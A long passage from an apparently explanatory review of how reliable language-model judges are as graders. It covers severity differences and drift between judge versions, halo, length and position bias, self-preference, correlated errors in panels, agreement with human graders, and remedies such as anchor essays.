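A few reruns are still useful for finding the answers and criteria on which a judge's verdicts vary. Narad and colleagues used reruns to find unstable criteria for HumorBench, which they then rewrote or dropped. For the ice answer, the average score over ten runs is 0.87 when six of them mark the structure criterion "met", and a majority vote gives 1.00. If the rubric's author meant that an answer has to describe the open structure, the right score is 0.67, and more runs won't bring either figure closer to it. The author would have to say in the criterion whether "its molecules arrange themselves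 differently" is enough.

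## How far apart are different judges, and versions of the same judge?

A judge can give an essay the same mark ten times and be too strict every time. Exam boards have this problem with human markers, and education researchers have studied it for about a century. Besides severity, they measure the halo effect, in which one impression influences several marks, and drift, a change in severity over time, such as a marker becoming stricter over a long day. A language-model judge's severity can change suddenly when a new version replaces the old one.

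Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers have justified language-model judges mainly by how well their marks correlate with human marks. But correlation can't show how harshly a judge marks compared with humans.

### Twelve judges on the same essays

The fullest measurements come from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), in which 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen marked 2,377 student essays at least three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which gives up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The other 1,400 were English essays from the public ASAP collection. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data.

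The table shows six of the judges on the ENEM essays, including the most lenient and the strictest.

| Judge | Average difference from human marks (out of 1,000) | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

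The strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average, but the correlations of all 12 lay between 0.47 and 0.56. The formula for the correlation between human marks $h_i$ and a judge's marks $j_i$ shows how this is possible:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})(j_i - \bar{j})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (j_i - \bar{j})^2}}$$

The correlation formula uses only the distance of each of the judge's marks from the judge's own average, $\bar{j}$. If the judge takes 189 points off every essay, its average also falls by 189 and the distances stay the same. Suppose a human gives three essays 400, 600 and 800. A judge that marks 30 points higher gives 430, 630 and 830, and one that marks 189 points lower gives 211, 411 and 611. Both have a correlation of 1 with the human, but with a pass mark of 600, the first judge passes two essays and the second passes one.

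The human marks for the ENEM essays came from websites where students submit practice essays, and nobody recorded who the markers were. The claim that Llama 3.3 70B is 30 points too lenient depends on those markers, but the 219-point gap between judges does not. The ASAP essays have a better standard because two trained people marked each one. On each of the four ASAP sets, the two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the highest and lowest of the 11 judges' averages was 15% to 33% of it. Every judge was stricter than the humans on every set. Eleven markers will spread over a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times the humans'.

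Severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the ENEM scores, compared with 0.2% in Lin's exam study. One likely reason is that most of Lin's questions had an official answer, which an essay can't have. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lin's judges also gave similar marks to one another when grading essays. But those judges came from only two model families, and they were marking strong answers near the top of the scale. Sunkavalli's judges were also limited to 100 tokens per response, which left no room to write out their reasoning before marking.

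A judge's severity also depends on the rubric, so a measurement made with one rubric may not hold for another. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order from lenient to strict (Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.89). When he reworded the English one, the order changed considerably (0.56). Asking for one overall ENEM mark instead of five separate ones made some judges much stricter and others more lenient.

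A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On ENEM, the judges marked the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human marks on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this difference comes from chance errors in the human marks, because the essays with the lowest marks include some that a human happened to mark too low. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted the ASAP essays by one rater's marks and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges' marks were still compressed towards the middle on two of the four sets, but the effect disappeared on the third and reversed on the fourth.

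### What happens when the judge is updated

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the ENEM essays. Four pairs are successive versions of the same model, and the fifth, the Llama pair, spans two generations.

| Change of judge | Change in average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
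| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, even after a correction for testing several pairs. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next, so the direction of a change isn't predictable. If a school used Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next, its students' writing would seem to get 133 points worse even if the essays hadn't changed. Sunkavalli accessed every judge through Amazon's cloud platform, so he couldn't tell how much of each change came from the model and how much from the software that runs it.

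In four of the five pairs, agreement with human marks, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed along with severity. This contradicted his expectation of "silent drift", in which severity changes but agreement stays the same. During the study, the platform also cut off his access to Claude Sonnet 4 before it had marked the English essays, so he could not compare it with its replacement on them.

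### Two effects that the audit did not establish

Sunkavalli also tested whether severity leads people to choose the wrong judge. A judge that grades well but strictly might rank below a worse judge on weighted kappa. He estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, corrected for it on the other half and ranked the judges again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to 0.107. The test could not rule out effects smaller than about 0.11. It also covered only the ranking of judges, not how judges rank other models on public leaderboards.

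The result for halo is also unsettled. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remains between a judge's marks for different competencies after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. The judges averaged 0.26 on ENEM, and the trained human raters averaged 0.15 on ASAP. The difference narrowly met the criterion he had set in advance for concluding that judges show more halo than people.

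However, the comparison used different essays, rubrics and languages. When the judges marked the same ASAP essays as the humans, on the same traits, the result reversed. On one set, the judges' median was 0.19 and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the judges' median was 0.37 and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. The humans' figures were much higher than before because the statistical model now also included the judges. Sunkavalli added this check only after seeing the first result and regards the question as open.

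### Anchor essays and other remedies

After the pre-registered tests, Sunkavalli tried several remedies. The simplest is to have people mark a small set of anchor essays, find the average difference between the judge's marks and theirs, and subtract it from all the judge's later marks. Without a correction, the judges' typical error (the square root of the average squared error) on ENEM was 191 points. It fell to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Correcting the spread of the marks as well reduced it to 154, but this further reduction was too small to distinguish from chance.

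More anchor essays wouldn't help much, because subtracting a constant removes only one part of the error:

$$\text{total error}^2 = \text{average difference}^2 + \text{remaining error}^2$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a total error of 243 points and an average difference of 189, so perfectly correcting for that difference would leave an error of 153. Llama 3.3 70B had a total error of 183 and an average difference of only 30, so the same correction would leave 181. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest of the twelve judges, would go from the largest error to about the smallest. The error after correction is therefore a better basis for choosing a judge.

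Nova Lite was poor at deciding which essays should pass, even after correction. With a pass mark of 600 and the human marks as the reference, it at first wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. Correcting it with 100 anchor essays reduced the wrong fails to 10% but raised the wrong passes to 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

To check whether a new version marks higher or lower on average, a user can have the old and new versions mark the same 20 essays and test whether the average difference is zero, which requires no human marks. This test would have detected each of the four larger changes in the table at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change in Claude Opus would take about 100 essays. The difference between two versions' marks had a standard deviation of at least 47 points across essays, so the average difference over 20 essays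 is uncertain by at least $47/\sqrt{20}$, or about 10 points. A real change of 19 points is hard to distinguish from noise of that size. It makes sense to save the old version's marks in advance in case the provider withdraws that version.

Once a change is detected, the new version needs its own anchor essays with human marks. In Sunkavalli's simulation, anchoring each version separately with 100 essays reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing on average, but a single correction could still be off by about 13 points.

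Marking each competency in a separate call reduced the halo in five of six cheaper judges and roughly halved the median across all six, from 0.31 to 0.16. This makes the marks more independent of each other, but not necessarily more accurate. RAND's comparison of evaluator designs found no consistent gain in accuracy from separate calls.

### Longer answers

A judge's bias towards certain kinds of answers, unlike its severity, can change how it ranks models, because some models write more of those answers than others.

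*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight current models each answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to every question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after the researchers controlled for which model wrote it. The models may be biased towards length, but longer medical answers may also be more complete, and doctors haven't yet finished reviewing the answers.

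A better test is to add words without adding content. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) did this by padding answers with a fixed, harmless piece of text. Its measure of bias towards padded answers was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models, which still favoured padding but by less.

Lin found no such preference when the judge had a rubric and a key. The doctors' questions also came with a rubric, but its five criteria were general, such as accuracy and completeness. A list of the required content is probably what helps, because the judge can use it to check whether the extra words earn any points. Without that list, a judge asked how complete an answer is may take length as a sign of completeness.

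### Answers and criteria in a given position

Yang and colleagues also measured an older problem, the effect of answer order on pairwise comparisons. Swapping the two answers changed 32% of the verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% of those from the MiniMax models. Newer MiniMax versions were not reliably more accurate than older ones, so upgrading a judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. It is still necessary to ask the judge about each pair twice, once in each order.

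Marking one answer at a time avoids that comparison, but the order of the marks in the rubric can still affect the judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weights judges on a scale from 1 to 5, rearranging the list of marks and their descriptions. Over ten arrangements, every mark appeared in each position twice, so a judge that ignored position would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

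When a judge marked several criteria in one call, their order also affected the marks. Moving a criterion within the list typically changed its average mark by 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale, and by 0.8 in the most extreme case. Marking each criterion in a separate call avoids this problem.

Averaging over the rearranged lists changed which of four answers came first on 15% to 41% of the prompts. Position bias probably accounts for only part of this, because the change was also common with GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias. With a fixed list, a judge gives whole-number marks that often tie, and averaging over ten lists can break those ties.

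Telling the judges to ignore the order had no effect, but giving them worked examples for the lowest and highest marks reduced the bias by about a third. Xu and colleagues recommend shuffling the list. Shuffling helped mainly with judges that had a strong bias to begin with. Where it improved agreement with human marks, three arrangements gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten did.

### The judge's own model family

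Ansari and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own answers by comparing the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the seven other judges gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7.

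Simply counting how often a judge prefers its own answers would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also ranked Opus first overall, so most of that preference may be deserved. Looking only at marks would also have been misleading, because a judge that marks everything strictly can still favour itself. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competition.

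Removing the five-criterion rubric made almost no difference to the judges' preference for their own answers (1.26 places, on a sample of 100 questions). Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so the judges weren't simply favoring their own names. The researchers suggest that the judges respond to features such as style and formatting. Another possible reason is that a model uses the same information, right or wrong, to answer and to judge. If it writes that ice floats because of trapped air, it will also accept that claim when judging.

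Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied yes-or-no criteria that a program can check, so they knew the right verdict in every case. They measured how often each judge passed criteria that an answer had failed, and compared the rate for the judge's own answers with the rate for unrelated models' answers. On instructions such as "use no commas", the two rates were similar, and only 2 of the 12 judges favoured their own answers by more than chance would explain.

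The preference was much stronger when the criterion was that the code passes a certain test. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code about 20 times as often as other models' code. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5 fails mainly on hard problems, where its mistakes are difficult to spot. But when the researchers grouped the answers by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

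Both kinds of criteria are objective, but a judge can find a comma by reading the text. To predict whether code passes a test, the judge has to work out what the code does. If the judge also wrote the code, it may repeat the mistake it made then. A key supplies what the judge would otherwise have to work out. This would explain why Lin found no family preference, though he tested only one model per family. None of these studies tested this directly by giving the same judges the same answers with and without a key.

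On HealthBench, which has no answer key, judges' preference for themselves could change the ranking of models with similar scores. After adjusting for how strict each judge was overall, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many. Two Llama models showed no clear preference for themselves. The scores were compared with a majority vote of five models, which may share some of these biases. Negative criteria and criteria about communication or emergency referrals were more susceptible to this bias than criteria about accuracy. On the instruction-following tasks, Pombal and colleagues found that the bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked criteria.

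### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

Few evaluators have time to build such tests for every judge they use. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from RAND that generates them automatically. Dev and colleagues released the software in February 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and change the code.

The user supplies a set of graded answers, a rubric and a judge, and a language model rewrites the answers. Some rewrites should change the judge's mark, for example because a good answer now breaks the rubric. Others change only the layout, wording or length, and the mark should stay the same. The software also submits identical copies, writes new answers for each level of a scale, and edits records of AI agents' work so that the records break or satisfy the rubric. A person can accept, correct or reject each test before it goes to the judge.

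RAND tested the software with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and two Claude models as judges, using material from four benchmarks. No judge did well on everything. On two sets of harmful requests with yes-or-no verdicts, the judges' average results ranged from 61% to 79%. On school essays marked from 1 to 6, the averages ranged from 37% to 53%. Llama 4 Maverick was the cheapest judge and did about as well as the others or better.

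Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout affect judges more than changes in wording, but the essay results don't support this well. The judges gave the expected mark to 60% of the paraphrased essays and 35% to 53% of those with a new layout, but to only 38% of the identical copies. They often missed the expected mark even when nothing had changed, so much of the failure must have a cause other than layout. The judges may be strict, since the software counts how often a judge gives the expected mark, and a strict judge will miss it on every version of an essay. Comparing each altered essay's mark with the same judge's mark for the original would separate the effect of the change from the effect of strictness.

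The trial also used only about ten to sixteen examples from each benchmark. If a judge gets 5 out of 10 right, its true accuracy could be from about 19% to 81%. The software is useful for finding faults in a particular judge, but the trial had too few examples to rank the judges.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Evaluators often use a panel of judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time ($0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2$). If they all err on the same answers, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

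Experiments from September and October 2026 showed that judges' errors overlap heavily even when the judges work in different ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, with three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The comparison used 5,003 verdicts from seven benchmarks with human marks. Jev was often about as accurate as the language models, which cost 16 to 325 times as much.

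The researchers then took the 84 wrong verdicts that Jev was most confident about on criteria with graded levels. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on the same items, and 96.0% of them repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have done so. Strict judges often give the same low mark, so the researchers based this expected figure on how often each model gave the same wrong mark on comparable items. A second model of Jev's type, Perplexity's Decider, gave a similar result (86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%).

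Some of these shared errors may not be real mistakes. On the benchmarks with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions the judges never saw. On a set of essays by learners of English, human raters gave one of the top two levels 36% of the time, while Jev and the three language models did so at most 4% of the time. The judges had only a short description of each level, so they may all have read "good" more strictly than the raters did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest showing the judges example essays for each level, but they haven't tested this.

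As a result, no typical panel was reliably more accurate than its best member. Letting Jev decide the items it was confident about and sending the rest to a language model saved money, but even with the most favourable settings, this approach was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge in the same price class. Using more expensive models for the second stage hardly changed this.

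Repeated votes from one judge overlap even more. If the errors of $n$ votes have an average correlation $\rho$, their average is only as precise as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.7 between repeated votes by the same MiniMax model, so five votes are worth about 1.3 independent ones. For the Qwen3 models the correlations were above 0.94. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

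Averaging a panel's scores can't correct a bias that all its judges share. All 11 of Sunkavalli's judges were stricter than the humans on the ASAP essays, so their average would still have been about 19% of the scale too low. Detecting a shared bias like this requires anchor essays scored by humans.

Panels help with faults that their members don't share. If eight models each judge every model's answers, a model's preference for itself affects only one of the eight verdicts on each of its answers. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five model families reduced own-model bias without making the verdicts less accurate, although some bias remained. A panel also limits the effect of accidentally choosing an unusually strict or lenient judge.

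People who check a panel's work tend to look at the verdicts on which the judges disagreed. They should also grade a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because an error that all the judges share would otherwise go unnoticed.

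## How closely do judges match human graders, and do humans agree?

Researchers validate a judge by comparing its marks with human marks, but human graders disagree with each other, as they did on the computer-vision exam and the student essays.

In the usual procedure, two people mark each item independently and then settle their disagreements, sometimes with a third person's help. This gives one final mark per item, and the researchers count how often the judge gives the same mark. They often compare that figure with how often the two people agreed at first, but the comparison favours the judge. Suppose the two graders disagree on a share $d$ of yes-or-no items. On each of those items, exactly one of them matches the final mark. If nobody overturns the marks they agreed on, the average grader matches the final marks at a rate of

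$$1 - \frac{d}{2}$$

If two graders agree on 80% of the items and each disagreement is settled in favor of one of them, each grader matches the final marks 90% of the time on average. A judge that matches the final marks 85% of the time is therefore worse than the average grader, even though 85% is higher than the graders' agreement with each other. The 90% slightly overstates the graders' accuracy, because a mistake they both make counts as correct.

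### Verdicts on single criteria

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges on RuVerBench, which has 2,458 pairs, each with a long text and a single criterion. About two thirds of the texts are research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and the rest are records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400. Two independent groups of people decided whether each text met its criterion. They agreed on 90.4% of the pairs (kappa 0.808) and rechecked the pairs they disagreed on against the evidence.

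The table shows results from the June 2026 study in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing gives 50.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Average human group | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best judge for each kind of text did about as well as the human groups, even though the humans' figures have the advantage described above. But the criteria were unusually clear. The researchers had removed about 6% of the original ones because people couldn't mark them reproducibly. For example, one required the "most up-to-date" information but gave no date.

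The judges' main mistakes were accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding records and lenient with research reports.

The errors of the three strongest judges overlapped by 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding records. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both of them made, independent errors would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. On that reading, the judges shared mistakes several times more often than chance would explain, which is consistent with the evidence that judges make the same mistakes.

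*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reported much worse results. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4 on the easy set and 56.0 on the hard set, barely better than guessing. The hard-set score is low mostly because of how the researchers chose the items. Four judges first graded answers against whole lists of criteria, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed. The judges then graded those criteria one at a time, and the ones they now agreed on became the easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the rest, and the ones on which these two agreed became the hard set. It contains 1,452 of the original 20,685 criteria, or 7%.

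Models produced the reference marks in *RubricEval*. Two people checked a sample of 160 marks and agreed with 85.0% of them (kappa 0.702), so a judge that always agreed with people would score only about 85. o3, which had helped produce the marks, got the top score on the hard set, 84.8.

On a smaller set with human marks, the four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they were unanimous, but the majority was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. Disagreement between judges is therefore a useful sign that a person should check an item.

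### Prompts, batches and votes

Peng and colleagues used a fifth of RuVerBench to test some common choices in judge setup. With a prompt that demanded explicit and complete evidence, Qwen3.5-27B improved by 11.8 points on coding records and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but Kimi K2.6 got 9.2 points worse. A prompt that accepted equivalent wording made five of the six judges worse on the same records. The researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but the evidence is mixed, since Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six. Each result depends on only about 170 coding items, so changes of a few points could be chance.

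Putting several criteria in one call made little consistent difference for research reports. For coding records, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points. RAND found no consistent advantage in separate calls, partly because most of its tests used much shorter texts, and a judge can check several criteria against a short text without searching for the evidence.

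Pan and colleagues also found that separate calls worked better. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 82.2 with one criterion per call and 70.4 with the whole list. But their method favours separate calls. Judges disagreed on the easy set when they had the whole list, and the marks for that set are the verdicts they then gave one criterion at a time. The RuVerBench result is better evidence because people set the marks.

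They also had three judges grade the same answers from one model, a comparison that doesn't depend on those marks. With the whole list in one call and no written reasoning, the model's score ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. With separate calls and written reasoning, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

Taking the majority vote over repeated runs of the judge helped in both parts of RuVerBench, especially with coding records. Three to five votes gave most of the gain. The errors that remained were mostly ones the judge made in every run.

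### Physicians' marks

HealthBench, a 2025 medical benchmark, treated each criterion as a yes-or-no question and used macro-F1 to compare its judge's verdicts with physicians'. Two later benchmarks followed it in using macro-F1, and both also reported how well physicians agreed with each other.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for use in Japan. Pairs of physicians independently decided which criteria a model's answers met. On 911 items both marked, they agreed 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51 and a macro-F1 of 0.756. The researchers then settled the disagreements and compared nine judge configurations with the final marks. All nine scored higher than the physicians had against each other, from 0.795 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B.

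By a rough estimate, the best judge matched the final marks slightly less often than the average physician. The physicians disagreed on 24.4% of the items, so the average physician would match the final marks about 87.8% of the time. The best judge's macro-F1 of 0.851 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 85%.

The Japanese physicians also found errors in the rubrics. More than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original HealthBench. One criterion subtracted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and one rubric both added 7 points and subtracted 10 for advice to stop the same medication. Even if a judge and a physician agreed perfectly on whether an answer meets such criteria, the score would still be wrong.

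Other criteria were right only in the country they came from. In a translated case about chest pain, the rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers met this criterion, but 48 did after the physicians changed the numbers to Japan's 119.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, made a more direct comparison. Two groups of Chinese physicians graded 11 models' answers to 250 cases, with 30 criteria per case, so each group made 82,500 decisions. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's. The table shows how well three judges agreed with each group.

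| Judge | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' marks | 0.844 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |

This comparison is fairer because it measures both judges and physicians against another group's unadjusted marks. The untrained judges agreed with the physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other, and the trained judge agreed with them more closely.

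A judge can agree with human graders more often than they agree with each other if it makes fewer random errors than they do, so agreement between humans is not an upper limit on how well a judge can do. Suppose two physicians are each right 87% of the time and err independently. They will agree with each other about 77% of the time ($0.87^2 + 0.13^2$), but a judge that is always right will agree with each of them 87% of the time.

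The trained judge had another advantage because the researchers apparently tested it on the same 250 cases used in training, although the answers came from models it hadn't seen. It could have learned how these physicians interpreted these particular criteria and might do less well on new criteria.

GPT-5.1 was much stricter than either group of physicians, marking 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with their 51.0% and 54.3%. This affected the models' scores more than their ranking. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.1 and the trained judge had four of their top five models in common.

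### Where the rubric leaves room for interpretation

Averages over many items can hide where graders disagree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, June 2026) looked at individual questions from a mock Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers, five for each of three questions. Every grader had the question, a reference answer and the official grading rules.

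On two of the questions, the examiners and a panel of three leading judges were equally consistent, each with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. On the third, the examiners' alpha was −0.34, meaning they disagreed more than they would have by chance.

The grading rules combine the correctness of the final answer, which a grader can check against the model answer, with the quality of the reasoning, which takes interpretation. A correct answer gets 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good.

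The third question was about the authority of company directors and depended on an exception for outsiders who act in good faith. In three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule, not the section with the exception. The official rules don't specify how serious that omission is. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points, and the other two gave them 6 to 8.

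Of the 26 judges, 22 gave these answers an average of 5 to 8 points, close to the two lenient examiners. Three had averages between those of the lenient and strict examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, and it wasn't consistently strict. If each judge had chosen a reading at random in the same proportions as the examiners, about nine would have been strict.

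Choosing a judge by its agreement with a human panel will favour the majority's reading, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue, but this doesn't explain their result, because they included all 26 judges whether or not they agreed with the panel. The judges may have shared a preference for the lenient reading, or that reading may be more natural. The study had one strict examiner and three answers, so it can't show whether the strict reading is an established minority view or one person's habit.

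High agreement among judges doesn't show that a rubric has only one reasonable interpretation. The structure criterion in the ice rubric, for example, can be read in more than one way. Several people can find such ambiguities by independently grading a few answers before the judge grades the rest.

### Lawyers' scores and lawyers' preferences

Experts may also prefer a different answer from the one that scores higher on a rubric. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *JudgmentBench* (May 2026) with 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. For each task, they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write three answers of deliberately different quality. Practising lawyers gave 1,539 scores using expert-written rubrics and made 1,530 direct comparisons between two answers.

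The comparisons recovered the intended order far better than the rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150. They also took less than half the time. The same pattern held when language models did the grading.

The difference is much smaller for single judgements. Individual comparisons favoured the intended answer 66.9% of the time and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Each pair of answers was compared about 17 times. If those comparisons were independent, a majority of 17 would favour the intended answer about 93% of the time, so combining many judgements turned a modest advantage into a nearly perfect ranking.

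The prompts also determined which answer counted as better. If the prompts changed style or persuasiveness more than legal content, a rubric that mainly lists content should give the answers similar scores. The result is still a reason to check whether a rubric's total reflects what experts value. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians' own answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average.

In *SoK*, an October 2026 review of legal grading, Nagl considers this evidence and still recommends rubrics as the default. A rubric lets a candidate see the standard and challenge how the examiner applied it, whereas a preference comes without reasons. Nagl finds that writing a rubric for the specific task is the most effective way to bring a model judge's marks closer to human ones. But studies compare judges with different kinds of human marks and rarely report how well the human graders agreed with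 each other.

A judge's correlation with human marks can depend heavily on which marks are used. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for one professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. Even a perfect judge's expected correlation with a set of marks is at most the square root of their reliability, which is 0.76 for one professor and 0.98 for the average. A correlation of 0.75 would therefore be excellent against one professor's grades but much less impressive against the average.

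German exam law also requires graders to accept a defensible solution that differs from the model answer, and not to penalise an error again in later steps that depend on it. Nagl found no study that tested an automatic grader on either requirement. The evidence so far supports using judges to give practice feedback, score benchmarks and assist examiners, but not to replace examiners when a grade counts.

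### When more than one mark is right

The usual validation procedure assumes that every item has one correct mark, but Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that a grader could often reasonably give more than one. They call this "rating indeterminacy". If the instructions allow only one mark, the grader has to pick, and people and judges may pick differently.

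This can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. Suppose there are 20 answers to the ice question. Ten clearly meet or miss the structure criterion. For the other ten, every human grader thinks both "met" and "unmet" are reasonable, but chooses "unmet" when forced to pick one.

- Judge A is right about all ten clear answers and marks the doubtful ones "met". It agrees with the human marks on 10 of 20 answers.
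- Judge B is wrong about three of the clear answers and marks the doubtful ones "unmet". It agrees on 17 of 20.

Judge B looks much better, but it is the only one that gives marks the graders would call wrong.

The graders' choices alone can't reveal the problem. If $f$ is the share of undecided graders who choose "met" when forced, then

$$P(\text{chooses met}) = P(\text{accepts only met}) + f \cdot P(\text{accepts both})$$

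If 30% of graders choose "met", the other 70% may all think "met" is wrong, or they may all accept both marks and choose "unmet" out of habit. Guerdan and colleagues therefore propose asking graders to select every mark they consider reasonable. In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the standard single-mark method chose judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the new method. This difference matters only to someone who accepts that several marks can be right.

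One objection is that many uses need a single decision, such as whether to block a text or pass a candidate. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, graders first say which marks are reasonable, and the evaluator then makes the decision, for example by counting a text as toxic if at least a certain share of graders accept that label. The cutoff is a policy choice, so a cautious filter might block a text that 20% of graders consider toxic, while another might block it only at 50%.

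This makes the decision explicit, but it requires a new kind of human marking, because existing datasets usually contain only forced choices. If graders are undecided because a criterion is vague, rewriting the criterion may work better for both people and judges. The approach is more useful when the subject itself is ambiguous, as with offensive language, whose meaning depends on who is speaking to whom.

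### Predicting the spread of human marks

A judge could also predict how much people will disagree. In *ORCA*, Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to do this for answers to questions about audio recordings. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated one answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and another 1, 3, 3 and 5. The averages are similar, at 3.2 and 3.0, but people largely agreed only on the first answer.

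For each answer, ORCA predicts two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a curve called a Beta distribution over scores from 0 to 1. The mean and variance are

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}$$

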